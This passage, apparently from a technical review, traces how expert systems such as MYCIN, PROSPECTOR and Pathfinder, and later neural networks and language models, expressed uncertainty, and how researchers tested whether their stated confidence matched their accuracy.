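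The developers' defence was that MYCIN made good decisions. Adams had accepted this, and suggested that the program escaped the problems because its chains of reasoning were short and its hypotheses simple. The developers agreed that MYCIN seldom used the faulty parts of the arithmetic. Many rules started from conditions that were known for certain, so there was little uncertainty to multiply along a chain, and often only one rule bore on a conclusion, so there was nothing to combine. This is a good defence of MYCIN, but it does little to justify certainty factors in general, because other developers went on to use them in programs that might have longer chains and more overlapping evidence.

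The developers also argued that they could get only one number per rule. A full analysis needed separate figures for probabilities and for the costs and benefits of treatment, which infectious disease experts were unwilling or unable to provide. The developers could not insist on independent findings either. Patients often arrived with some test results missing, so the team deliberately wrote overlapping rules. For example, a high fever and a high white cell count both indicate a severe infection, and a program that used only one of them would fail whenever it was unavailable. When both were present, the program could count the same evidence twice. The developers tried to limit this by grouping related findings in one rule and giving overlapping rules smaller numbers, but they described their solution as "not entirely satisfactory".

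Heckerman did not dispute MYCIN's performance, and thought that careful treatment of uncertainty might not be critical to it. Shortliffe kept his doubts about probability until someone had built a large program with it. In his foreword to Heckerman's 1991 book, he writes that most earlier work on belief networks had been theoretical and that Pathfinder convinced him the method was practical. A year later, the two men published *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, which concludes that belief networks overcome many of the limitations of the certainty-factor model Shortliffe had helped to invent.

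## 1975 to 1990: tests of how much the numbers mattered

MYCIN's developers answered criticism of certainty factors by pointing to the quality of the program's advice. Many builders of expert systems also thought that a program's conclusions hardly depended on how it handled uncertainty. Wise and Henrion (1986), in *A Framework for Comparing Uncertain Inference Systems to Probability*, found no experiment that had tested this belief. In tests run between 1975 and 1990, MYCIN's choice of drugs barely depended on its exact numbers, but on other tasks the method of handling uncertainty made a large difference. Researchers very rarely checked whether conclusions held with 90% certainty were right nine times in ten.

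### Checking the arithmetic on simulated cases

Shortliffe and Buchanan included a first check of their combining formula in their 1975 paper. They used simulated patients, for whom every frequency is known, so they could calculate the exact certainty factor for several findings together and compare it with the formula's result. The two differed most where the findings were strongly related.

Yadrick and colleagues later tested PROSPECTOR in a similar way. They generated 800 small problems, each with two pieces of evidence and one conclusion, and gave the program the true probabilities so that no expert's misjudgement could affect the result. In some problems, either piece of evidence alone supported the conclusion but the two together counted against it. PROSPECTOR's error on such problems often exceeded 50 percentage points. The researchers excluded these problems as outside the program's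 scope, which left 139. They tested each one with 25 combinations of certainty about the evidence. The average error was 1.4 points when the two pieces of evidence were independent and 2.2 when they were not.

These averages look good because they include many problems in which the evidence hardly mattered. PROSPECTOR's errors grew as the evidence became more informative. In one of the researchers' examples, which resembles parts of the program's real mineral models, a conclusion has a prior probability of 5%, and two rare clues are independent of each other. The first clue alone raises the probability to 60%, the second alone to 70%, and both together to 95%.

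Suppose a geologist thinks each clue is as likely to be present as absent. The conclusion has a probability of 3% with neither clue, 59% with only the first, 70% with only the second, and 95% with both. These four cases are equally likely, so the average is 57%. PROSPECTOR instead calculates the effect of each half-believed clue separately, which gives 32% and 37%, and then multiplies the two effects to get 84%.

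Wise and Henrion tried several methods on a set of rules for diagnosing accidents in a nuclear reactor. They measured errors against the probabilities that followed from the rules with the fewest extra assumptions. In one of their four tests, MYCIN's method was off by an average of 24 points on the intermediate conclusions, compared with 8 for a simple method that assumed independence. MYCIN's method overstated the strength of the evidence, and fuzzy-set rules overstated it even more. Wise and Henrion offered these results as an illustration because they came from only one set of rules.

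### Rounding MYCIN's certainty factors

An error of 20 points does no harm if the decision stays the same. In 1979, Bill Clancey and Greg Cooper tested how far this was true of MYCIN by rounding the certainty factors in its rules to coarser and coarser scales. A scale with five intervals allowed only 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, while a scale with two intervals allowed only 0, 0.5 and 1. They rounded negative numbers in the same way. They then ran ten meningitis cases on each scale and compared the results with those of the unmodified program. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* gives the outcome:

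| Intervals in the scale | Same organisms, same treatment | Different organisms, same treatment | Different organisms, different treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 6 | 3 |

The tests with ten and five intervals were mild because rounding left many rules unchanged. Most of MYCIN's certainty factors were close to 0.8 or 0.2, and both scales include those values. With three intervals, 0.8 becomes 0.67 and 0.2 becomes 0.33. With two, a rule of 0.8 becomes certain and a rule of 0.2 has no effect. Even with two intervals, seven of the ten patients would have received the same drugs.

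Meningitis was a good test case because Victor Yu had insisted in 1976 that his meningitis rules were sensitive to their certainty factors. MYCIN's developers attributed the stable treatment mainly to the fact that one drug often works against many organisms, so the list of suspected organisms can change without changing the prescription. MYCIN's short chains of reasoning also gave errors little chance to build up.

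This result weakens the developers' main defence of certainty factors. If MYCIN would have prescribed nearly the same drugs with much cruder numbers, its good prescriptions are not evidence that the original numbers were accurate.

### MYCIN against the specialists

MYCIN's prescriptions were good, but its developers needed three attempts to show this convincingly. *The Problem of Evaluation*, another chapter from their book, describes two early studies in which specialists reviewed MYCIN's advice on 15 patients with bacteria in the blood. Both studies found about 75% approval. The specialists knew they were judging a computer, which may have made them stricter, and nobody knew what score a human expert would have received.

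Yu, Fagan and colleagues fixed both problems in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (1979). A physician who did not know how MYCIN worked chose ten difficult and varied meningitis cases. MYCIN, five Stanford faculty specialists, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. The researchers added the treatment each patient had actually received. Eight specialists from other institutions then judged all 100 prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that one prescriber was a program.

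| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" (out of 80) | Cases acceptable to most evaluators (out of 10) | Cases where treatment missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Best-rated faculty specialist | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Average of five faculty specialists | 44.4 (55.5%) | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
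| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN had the highest rating of the ten, but it led the best specialist by only two ratings out of 80, so the safe conclusion is that it did about as well as the specialists. Neither MYCIN nor the physicians who had treated the patients missed a treatable organism, but MYCIN also avoided unnecessary drugs. The physicians gave two or three drugs in eight of the cases, and in six of those eight, one drug or none would have been enough.

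The evaluators often disagreed with one another, so a score of 65% is better than it may sound. In one case, MYCIN prescribed penicillin, as did four evaluators. The other four wanted a second drug as well and judged MYCIN's prescription unacceptable.

This test was unusually careful for its time, but the evaluators rated prescriptions and never saw a certainty factor. Their ratings therefore could not show whether organisms with a certainty factor of 0.7 were found more often than those with 0.4.

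### Pathfinder: one set of probabilities, three methods

Researchers changed the inference method in Pathfinder, a program for diagnosing lymph-node diseases, while keeping the expert's knowledge the same. An early version used a method inspired by Dempster-Shafer theory, and the project's expert, the pathologist Bharat Nathwani, was satisfied with its diagnoses. *Toward Normative Expert Systems* (Heckerman, Horvitz and Nathwani, 1992) reports that the team then switched to Bayes' theorem without telling him. After running several cases, he exclaimed that the program had become much more accurate.

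Heckerman followed this up with a formal test in *An Empirical Comparison of Three Inference Methods* (1988). All three methods started from Nathwani's estimates of how common each disease was and how often each finding occurred in it.

- Simple Bayes applied Bayes' theorem on the assumption that findings were independent among patients with the same disease.
- The odds-likelihood method multiplied each disease's odds by a likelihood ratio for each finding, then rescaled the results to add up to 1. It also assumed that findings were independent among patients without the disease.
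- The naive Dempster-Shafer method took the probability of a disease given each finding alone, and combined these probabilities with MYCIN's formula for supporting evidence.

The odds-likelihood method and the naive Dempster-Shafer method both use, in effect, MYCIN's formula, but with different inputs. The first uses belief updates and the second uses levels of belief. Horvitz and Heckerman had described this confusion between updates and levels.

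Heckerman drew 26 cases at random from those that other pathologists had referred to Nathwani, with no diagnosis repeated. A pathology resident examined the slides and recorded the findings. Nathwani saw only this list and gave his own probabilities for the diseases. He then saw the three methods' results, unlabelled and in random order, rated each from 0 to 10, and gave his probabilities again. Heckerman dropped two cases because Nathwani found the findings confusing. In both, simple Bayes and the odds-likelihood method had given every disease a probability of zero, so leaving them out helped those two methods.

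The reference diagnosis for each case was the one that would do the patient the least expected harm, given Nathwani's final probabilities. Heckerman measured harm in micromorts, each a one-in-a-million chance of death. Mistaking Hodgkin's disease for a viral infection is often fatal, whereas Nathwani rated a few weeks of needless antibiotics as a harm of about 10 micromorts. The harm and the ratings in the table are averages weighted toward common diseases.

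| Method | Matches with the reference diagnosis (out of 24) | Extra harm from wrong diagnoses (micromorts) | Expert's rating (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Bayes | 17 | 831 | 8.52 |
| Odds-likelihood | 17 | 831 | 7.33 |
| Naive Dempster-Shafer | 12 | 10,587 | 0.03 |

Using the naive Dempster-Shafer method instead of simple Bayes was as bad as accepting an extra 1% chance of death. It did worse partly because it could not count evidence against a disease. If a finding never occurs in a disease, the probability of the disease given that finding is 0, and adding 0 in MYCIN's formula leaves the score unchanged. The method also counted the frequency of a disease again with every finding. Heckerman suspected that the first fault did more damage.

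The odds-likelihood method's diagnoses were equally good, but Nathwani thought its probabilities were less accurate. An example based on Heckerman's shows how this can happen. Suppose three diseases are equally common and a patient has ten findings. Each finding occurs in 80% of patients with the first disease, 60% with the second and 20% with the third. Simple Bayes gives the first disease a probability of 95% and the second 5%. The odds-likelihood method compares each disease with the average of the other two. Each finding is more common in the second disease (60%) than in the others (an average of 50%), so it counts in favour of the second disease as well as the first. After all ten findings, and with the probabilities rescaled to add up to 100%, the first disease has 57% and the second 43%. Both methods rank the first disease highest, but a physician would act very differently on 95%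 and 57%.

In five cases, Nathwani preferred the odds-likelihood results. Heckerman's explanation is that some findings were related, so simple Bayes counted the same evidence twice and gave overconfident results. The odds-likelihood method also counted it twice, but it tended to flatten the probabilities, which partly offset the overconfidence.

The poor result for the naive Dempster-Shafer method is convincing despite the small number of cases. The difference in ratings between the other two methods is less secure, because a gap that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time. The standard throughout was agreement with Nathwani, the expert who had supplied the program's probabilities. Heckerman chose this standard because a good decision can turn out badly through bad luck. He also warned against extending the results to other fields.

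### Six methods in the hands of 60 people

A rough method such as certainty factors might still produce better systems than a sound one if people found it easier to use. In 1990, Vaughan and colleagues tested this on 60 volunteers from the aerospace company McDonnell Douglas, with ten using each of six methods.

The volunteers first learned to use temperature and pressure readings to judge whether an imaginary machine was malfunctioning. They guessed from each pair of readings and were then told the answer, until they were right about 85% of the time, close to the best possible score. The machine was malfunctioning in 90% of cases with both readings high, 20% with only one high, and 10% with both normal. Each volunteer then built a small expert system for the task, tested it and adjusted it until satisfied. The researchers ran each system on 30 new cases.

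| Method | Right when the readings agreed | Right when they conflicted |
|---|---|---|
| EMYCIN (certainty factors) | 90% | 31% |
| PROSPECTOR | 85% | 26% |
| Simplified probability | 87% | 74% |
| Linear regression | 85% | 53% |
| Fuzzy sets | 84% | 57% |
| Dempster-Shafer | 93% | 60% |

When the readings conflict, the machine is working about 80% of the time. Always answering "working" would therefore score about 80% on these cases, and always answering "malfunction" would score about 20%. The EMYCIN and PROSPECTOR systems scored close to 20%, so they must have reported a malfunction in most of the conflicting cases.

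During training, the people who built these systems had been no more likely than the other volunteers to guess "malfunction" when the readings conflicted, but the numbers they put into their systems for these cases were too high. On a common scale from 0 to 1, the EMYCIN users' estimates averaged 0.81 when only the pressure was high and 0.59 when only the temperature was. The PROSPECTOR users' averages were 0.80 and 0.71. The users of simplified probability also overestimated, but their averages, 0.43 and 0.40, were below one half.

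Certainty-factor arithmetic suggests one way this could happen. Suppose a volunteer writes one rule for high temperature and another for high pressure, and wants them to give a certainty factor of 0.9 for a malfunction when both readings are high. Each rule then needs a strength of about 0.68. But a single high reading now gives 0.68 for a malfunction, when the machine is probably working. Lowering the strengths corrects this, but the combined value then falls below 0.9 when both readings are high.

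A rule that applies only when both readings are high would avoid the conflict, and EMYCIN allowed such rules. Vaughan and colleagues concluded that the volunteers had trouble seeing how their rules interacted. Systems with explicit rules for conflicting readings were generally less accurate than systems without them. Simplified probability was easier to get right because volunteers stated directly how often the machine malfunctioned in each of the four situations, and changing one answer did not affect the other three.

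That advantage depends on having few situations, and each additional finding doubles their number. Vaughan and colleagues also point out that experienced experts may organize their knowledge differently from people who have just learned a simple task. For each method, at least one volunteer built a very accurate system, so the results show which methods were easy to misuse, not how well a skilled developer could use them.

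### Whether 90% meant nine times in ten

None of these tests compared a program's stated certainty with how often its conclusions were true. It is unclear how that comparison would have worked for MYCIN, because a certainty factor was meant to express a change in belief. Programs that gave probabilities could be checked directly, and the best candidates for this were those that took their figures from patient records.

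The surgeon F. T. de Dombal and his colleagues in Leeds built such a program for patients with acute abdominal pain. In a trial with 304 patients in the early 1970s, its diagnosis was right 91.8% of the time, compared with 79.6% for the most senior clinician who saw each patient. This is stronger evidence than specialists' approval because the program was judged against each patient's final diagnosis, but the trial measured only its accuracy and not its calibration.

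In *The Measurement of Performance in Probabilistic Diagnosis*, Hilden, Habbema and Bjerregaard (1978) directly addressed calibration, which they called reliability. They developed measures of how far a program departs from perfect reliability and statistical tests of whether chance could explain the departure. For example, if a program assigns a probability of 90% to each of 200 diagnoses, about 180 should be right. If 176 were right, chance could easily explain the difference, but 150 would show overconfidence.

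They also looked for size bias, their term for a program's tendency to diagnose common diseases too often. They illustrated their methods with data from a study of computer-aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain.

Most of these programs used simple Bayes, which could make them overconfident because it counts related symptoms as separate evidence. In *Bayesian diagnostic probabilities without assuming independence of symptoms*, Gammerman and Thatcher used hospital records of abdominal pain to estimate probabilities for nine diagnostic groups without treating symptoms as independent. *Evaluating the quality of a probabilistic diagnostic system using different inferencing strategies* compared three inference methods on 72 patients, using a program that diagnosed kidney masses. It measured accuracy, reliability and discriminating power separately and found trade-offs among them, so the best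 method depended on what the program was for.

The methods for checking calibration were in print a year before the blinded study of MYCIN's advice, but they needed many more cases than a panel of specialists could review. In 20 of its 24 test cases, for example, Pathfinder assigned a probability of about 95% to a single disease or a group of diseases with the same treatment and outlook. About 19 of those 20 conclusions should have been right if the probabilities were accurate, and about 17 if the true rate was only 85%, but 20 cases are too few to tell these two rates apart.

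## 2017 to 2023: the first confidence reports from language models

The tests of MYCIN and Pathfinder covered too few cases to check calibration. Language models are neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples by adjusting a large set of numerical weights. Developers of neural networks normally hold back thousands of examples for testing, so researchers could compare the models' confidence with outcomes from the start.

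### Overconfident classifiers and temperature scaling

The first warning about overconfidence came from research on networks that sort pictures and documents into categories. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) compared two networks that sort small photographs into 100 categories. LeNet, a five-layer design from 1998, had an average confidence close to its accuracy. A modern 110-layer network was more accurate but far too confident, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.165, compared with 0.049 for LeNet.

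Guo and colleagues begin their explanation with the penalty that training is meant to minimize, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the right category. This is a proper scoring rule, so it should reward honest probabilities. But a large network eventually gets nearly every training example right and can then lower the penalty further by becoming more confident. That extra confidence is unjustified on new photographs. In one training run, the error rate on them fell from 29% to 27% while the penalty rose. Guo and colleagues also found that deeper and wider networks were worse calibrated, but they did not claim to have proved that size was the cause.

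They also found a simple remedy, temperature scaling. Before a network produces probabilities, it computes a score $z_k$ for each category *k*. Temperature scaling divides every score by the same number *T*, called the temperature, before converting the scores into probabilities:

$$q_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose the scores for three categories are 4, 2 and 1. At a temperature of 1, which leaves the scores unchanged, the probabilities are 84%, 11% and 4%. At a temperature of 2, they are 63%, 23% and 14%. The same category still ranks first, so accuracy does not change. The developer chooses the temperature that gives the lowest penalty on examples held back from training.

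This adjustment cut the 110-layer network's ECE from 0.165 to 0.013. It lowered ECE in 18 of the 19 combinations of network and dataset that Guo and colleagues tried, and the exception was already well calibrated. The adjustment can't identify which answers are wrong. On a yes-or-no question, dividing the scores by *T* keeps all the answers in the same order of confidence, so AUROC doesn't change. The temperature also has to be chosen using examples like those the network will later process.

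Temperature scaling, the proposed remedy, has held up better than the diagnosis. It appears in most of the studies below, and *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) covers its mathematics. But among language models before post-training, larger ones turned out to be better calibrated.

### One question, four confidences

A classifier chooses from a fixed list, so each of its probabilities belongs to one answer. A language model writes text, and it can word the same answer in many ways. Researchers have used four main methods to get a confidence from it. Take the question "Who was the third president of the United States?", and suppose a model would give these answers with these probabilities (the figures are made up):

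| Answer as worded | Probability |
|---|---|
| Thomas Jefferson | 0.50 |
| Jefferson | 0.20 |
| It was Thomas Jefferson | 0.10 |
| John Adams | 0.15 |
| James Monroe | 0.05 |

The model correctly answers "Thomas Jefferson". The answer's token probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If "Thomas" has a probability of 0.5 and "Jefferson" is almost certain to follow, the product is about 0.5. This understates the model's confidence in Jefferson, because another 0.3 went to different wordings of the same answer. Longer answers also get lower probabilities because more numbers are multiplied together. Multiple-choice questions avoid both problems, since the answer is a single letter.

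Another method is to show the model the question with a proposed answer and ask whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false. The model's confidence is the probability it gives to "(A)", say 0.85, which researchers call P(True). This measures confidence in the claim rather than in its wording, so "Jefferson" and "Thomas Jefferson" should get similar probabilities.

A researcher can also ask the question several times and count how often the answers agree. The model might answer "Thomas Jefferson" five times out of ten, "Jefferson" twice, "It was Thomas Jefferson" once, and Adams and Monroe once each. Eight of the ten answers mean Jefferson, so the confidence is 0.8, whereas counting only identical wordings would give 0.5.

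Finally, the researcher can ask the model to write a probability next to its answer. It might write 0.95.

| Method | Confidence in Jefferson | What the researcher needs |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability of the answer | 0.50 | The model's token probabilities |
| Probability of "true" | 0.85 | The token probability of "(A)" |
| Agreement among ten answers | 0.80 | Ten responses, text only |
| Stated confidence | 0.95 | One response, text only |

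The methods in the first two rows require access to the model's internals, or at least its token probabilities, which many companies do not disclose. Without them, a researcher can still estimate P(True) by asking the model the true-or-false question repeatedly and counting how often it answers "true".

The methods fail in different cases. "Name any prime number below 208" has 46 right answers, so a model may give a different correct answer each time. Its token probability and agreement will then be low, while P(True) and stated confidence can still be high. Token probability and agreement can also be high for a wrong answer if the error is a popular one. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows", in which every word follows naturally from the ones before it. A model that has learned such an error may repeat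 it every time, so that its answers agree completely.

### Grouping answers by meaning

To count how many answers agree, a program has to recognize that "Jefferson" and "It was Thomas Jefferson" are the same answer. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, treat two answers as equivalent if a small language model judges that each implies the other in the context of the question. The researchers labeled 300 answers by hand, and the model's judgments matched their labels 92.7% of the time on one set of questions and 95.5% on another.

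They then measure how spread out the answers are with a quantity they call semantic entropy. If $p(c)$ is the total probability of all the wordings with meaning *c*, then

$$\text{semantic entropy} = -\sum_c p(c)\,\ln p(c)$$

The result is 0 if all the answers mean the same thing, and it rises as the probability spreads over more meanings. In the Jefferson example, the entropy of the five wordings is 1.33, which suggests high uncertainty. The entropy of the three meanings, with probabilities of 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05, is only 0.61. The formula uses token probabilities, but a researcher who lacks them can use each meaning's share of the sampled answers instead.

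Kuhn and colleagues tested the method on OPT, a family of openly available models. They drew ten answers per question from the largest model they used, with 30 billion parameters (adjustable weights). On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge quiz questions, the ten answers averaged 1.9 different meanings when the model got the question right and 3.9 when it got it wrong. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on questions about a supplied passage. Simply counting the different meanings gave 0.79 and 0.66.

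At a low sampling temperature, the model gives nearly the same answer every time, so there is little disagreement to measure. A high temperature produces more variety but also more errors. A temperature of 0.5 worked best on TriviaQA.

Semantic entropy is good for ranking answers, but it is not a probability. A user cannot tell from an entropy of 0.61 how often such answers are right, so comparing it with a treatment threshold would require first converting it to a probability using past results. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) kept the idea, added a theoretical derivation that, according to the paper, the original lacked, and got better results by sampling answers that differ more in meaning.

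### 2022: training GPT-3 to state its confidence

Early language models did not state useful probabilities without help. In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, to do so. They chose arithmetic because GPT-3's abilities at it were so unlike a person's that the model could not succeed by copying human expressions of doubt.

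For the 2022 paper "Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words", Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans gave GPT-3 about 10,000 addition and subtraction problems in many formats and recorded its answers. Each training example then consisted of a problem, GPT-3's own answer and a confidence equal to its accuracy on that type of problem. If GPT-3 got 61% of one type of subtraction problem right, for example, every problem of that type was labeled "61%". The label is rough because an easy problem gets a low figure if it belongs to a hard type. But unlike the certainty factors that experts gave for MYCIN, it was calculated by counting right and wrong answers.

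The researchers tested the trained model on two other kinds of arithmetic questions. One set had questions with several right answers, such as naming a prime number, and the other had harder questions that involved multiplication and division. The table gives Brier scores, where lower is better.

| Source of the confidence | Several right answers | Multiplication and division |
|---|---|---|
| Stated number, after training | 0.220 | 0.155 |
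| Token probability of the answer | 0.374 | 0.104 |
| Probability of "true", after training | 0.337 | 0.117 |
| One fixed confidence for every answer | 0.341 | 0.153 |

On questions with several right answers, the stated numbers were clearly best. Token probabilities did badly there because the right answers shared the probability, which made the figures far too low. On multiplication and division, the stated numbers came last, slightly behind a fixed figure used for every question. Lin and colleagues describe the model as moderately calibrated on new kinds of problem, which is fair for questions with several right answers but generous for multiplication and division.

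The researchers also tested whether GPT-3 had simply learned that long numbers are hard. A statistical model that used only the number of digits, the operation and the number format did worse than GPT-3 on both sets, though the difference was small on the questions with several right answers. Putting 50 examples in the prompt, with no training, worked almost as well as training on the full set. The researchers took this as tentative evidence that GPT-3 already had some internal information about which answers were likely to be right, and that the examples showed it how to report that information.

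Later work supported the claim that models can state a usable confidence but showed that GPT-3's ability to do so was limited. *Navigating the Grey Area* (2023) taught GPT-3 to add a phrase of doubt when its token probability was low. Its answers were correct 74% of the time with such a phrase and 83% without, a small difference in the right direction. When GPT-3 was taught to use phrases of certainty instead, its accuracy was 79% whether or not it used one.

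### 2022: models that judge their own answers

P(True) comes from a study at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters, nearly all of them before post-training.

They started with multiple-choice questions. When the prompt labeled the options with letters, the largest models gave well-calibrated probabilities across a wide range of subjects. Calibration improved with model size, unlike in image classifiers, and also improved when the prompt included a few solved examples. But it depended heavily on the format. When the researchers replaced one option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both got worse because the models tended not to choose it even when it was right.

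The models then answered open questions and judged their own answers. The tasks included quiz questions, arithmetic, school mathematics problems and short computer programs. P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50% when the prompt contained no examples. With 20 examples it was reasonably well calibrated, and answers that the 52-billion-parameter model rated above 50% were much more likely to be right than its answers in general. For short answers, judgement also improved if the model first saw five of its own attempts at the question, which let it compare an answer such as "James Monroe" with two attempts that read "Thomas Jefferson".

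The performance of P(True) depended heavily on the examples and the model. When Kuhn and colleagues tried it with ten examples on OPT models of up to 30 billion parameters, it did far worse than semantic entropy.

Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would get a question right. After training on quiz questions, the largest model's predictions had an AUROC of 0.864 on new quiz questions, but only 0.624 on school mathematics and 0.606 on guessing the last word of a passage. Adding three more tasks to the training, including the word-guessing one, raised the AUROC to 0.752 on mathematics and 0.853 on word-guessing. Some of what the model learned therefore carried over to school mathematics, which was never in the training, but a developer could not assume that confidence learned on one subject would be as reliable on another.

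Later evidence supports the "mostly" in the study's title. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) describes a model that correctly named lignite when asked for a type of brown, fibrous coal, but claimed not to know when asked first whether it knew the answer. Further training made its two responses agree.

### 2023: post-training and GPT-4

People mostly use language models after post-training, which changes their token probabilities. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares GPT-4 before and after post-training on part of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. The model's confidence in each answer was the probability it gave to that answer's letter, A to D. This confidence closely matched how often the answers were right before post-training, but the match was significantly worse afterward.

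GPT-4's probabilities could still be useful. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) used practice questions for the US medical licensing examination. When GPT-4 gave a group of answers an average probability of 96%, 93% of them were right, compared with only 55% for answers that its predecessor, GPT-3.5, gave a similar probability.

Kadavath and colleagues had already seen the same effect in a quick experiment on one of their own models. After training on human preferences, its probabilities looked very overconfident, but a temperature of 2.5 largely corrected them on three tests. Later studies confirmed the problem and mostly confirmed the remedy. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) found that two open models trained on preferences were poorly calibrated. Temperature scaling helped, but a special round of further training gave a lower calibration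 error. Researchers were still proposing corrections for post-trained models, such as *DiCal* (2026).

### 2023: stated numbers beat the alternative

Asking a model to state its confidence as a number is more attractive if post-training distorts token probabilities, which companies often keep secret anyway. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) tested whether post-trained models could do this without special training. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 1, Claude 2 and the chat version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta with 70 billion parameters. The questions came from TriviaQA, science exams (SciQ) and TruthfulQA, a set designed to elicit common misconceptions.

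The study compares the models' stated confidence with their "conditional probabilities". The researchers could not read these directly from most of the models, so they estimated them by asking each question ten times, grouping equivalent answers and taking the share of the most common one. In practice, they compared stated confidence with how often a model's answers agreed. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) of GPT-4.

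| Questions | Agreement among ten answers | Stated confidence, one guess | Stated confidence, four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.041 |
| SciQ | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.445 | 0.350 | 0.198 |

For the last column, the researchers asked the model for its four best guesses and a probability for each, then kept the guess with the highest probability. They borrowed this idea from psychologists, who found that people become less overconfident if they first consider how they might be wrong.

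Across the five models and three sets of questions, the single stated number had a lower ECE than agreement in 12 of 15 comparisons, and the four-guess version did in 14. The three exceptions for the single number all came from the two Claude models. Phrases such as "almost certain", which the researchers converted to numbers using a survey of 123 people, also often beat agreement. Asking the models to reason step by step did not improve calibration.

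The advantage in calibration did not extend to discrimination. Tian and colleagues also measured the accuracy of the answers left after discarding the least confident ones. On this measure, the single stated number beat agreement in 8 of the 15 comparisons and lost in 7.

### 2023: stated numbers are too high

A month later, Xiong and colleagues published much less encouraging results. They asked models to state their confidence on eight sets of questions, covering common sense, arithmetic, dates, counting, law and business ethics. The models were GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Vicuna, a small open model. Most of the models' figures were between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five. The researchers suggest that the models imitate the way people talk about confidence. The table shows the results averaged over the eight sets.

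| Model | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.520 | 0.513 |
| Vicuna | 0.461 | 0.525 |
| Llama 2 | 0.436 | 0.564 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.377 | 0.551 |
| GPT-4 | 0.180 | 0.627 |

GPT-3.5's confidence missed its accuracy by almost 38 percentage points on average, and its AUROC was hardly better than chance.

Better prompts reduced ECE, but sometimes only by raising accuracy. When GPT-4 reasoned step by step through school mathematics problems, it got 93.6% of them right and gave every answer a confidence of 100%. Its ECE was low, at 0.064, but its confidence didn't help to identify the wrong answers.

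Agreement among repeated answers was better than stated confidence at finding errors. Xiong and colleagues had GPT-3.5 solve the same mathematics problems five times with step-by-step reasoning. A single stated confidence level had an AUROC of 0.548, while agreement among the five answers had an AUROC of 0.927. The gain was smaller on the other four question sets, and agreement reached only 0.656 on professional law questions. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, the 2026 comparison described in the first section, reports a similar result.

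### How both results can hold

Much of the conflict arises because the two studies asked different questions. Tian and colleagues asked whether stated confidence was better than an alternative, while Xiong and colleagues asked whether it was good in absolute terms. On TruthfulQA, GPT-4's stated confidence had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.350, compared with 0.445 for agreement, which is better but still very poor. Where post-training has made a model's own probabilities overconfident, its stated confidence can be less overconfident than those probabilities and still be too high.

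The choice of questions accounts for much of the remaining difference. A model that writes 90% next to every answer has an ECE of zero on a set of questions where it gets 90% right, and 0.4 on a set where it gets half right. Tian and colleagues used only short factual questions, and they warned that their findings might not extend to reasoning. GPT-4's ECE was 0.024 on their TriviaQA questions and 0.310 on Xiong and colleagues' school mathematics problems, where the basic prompt did not ask for step-by-step reasoning.

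The prompts differed as well. Among the stated numbers in Tian and colleagues' tests, the lowest errors on the harder sets came from the prompt that asked for four guesses. When Xiong and colleagues used a prompt of this kind with GPT-3.5, the results moved towards those of the earlier study. These are averages over five sets of questions:

| Confidence from GPT-3.5 | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated, after step-by-step reasoning | 0.250 | 0.564 |
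| Stated, with several guesses | 0.178 | 0.652 |
| Agreement among five answers, each after step-by-step reasoning | 0.187 | 0.730 |

With several guesses, stated confidence was slightly better calibrated than agreement between repeated answers, as Tian and colleagues had found, but agreement was better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Agreement probably also works better for mathematics than for trivia. Calculation errors are likely to differ from one attempt to the next, so the wrong answers disagree, whereas a model that has learned a misconception will tend to repeat it. This would explain why agreement did so badly on TruthfulQA.

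Later work casts doubt on any general ranking of the methods. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) tested five open models on four question sets, keeping each answer and its stated confidence fixed and changing only the text that preceded the answer when its token probability was read. On average, this shifted the difference in ECE between stated confidence and token probability by 0.287, almost as much as the difference itself (0.304). In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, the change reversed which of the two was better calibrated. Most of the shift came from the wording of the instruction.

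## How closely the stated confidence of current models matches their accuracy

Tests in 2023 found three problems with the confidence that models stated. It was too high on average, it barely separated right answers from wrong ones, and it could be reliable on one kind of question but unreliable on another. On short questions, the best models of 2025 and 2026 are much less overconfident, and their stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones somewhat better. Reliability still varies with the kind of question, and models are still far too confident when they predict their own success at long programming tasks.

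### Hard questions and easy ones

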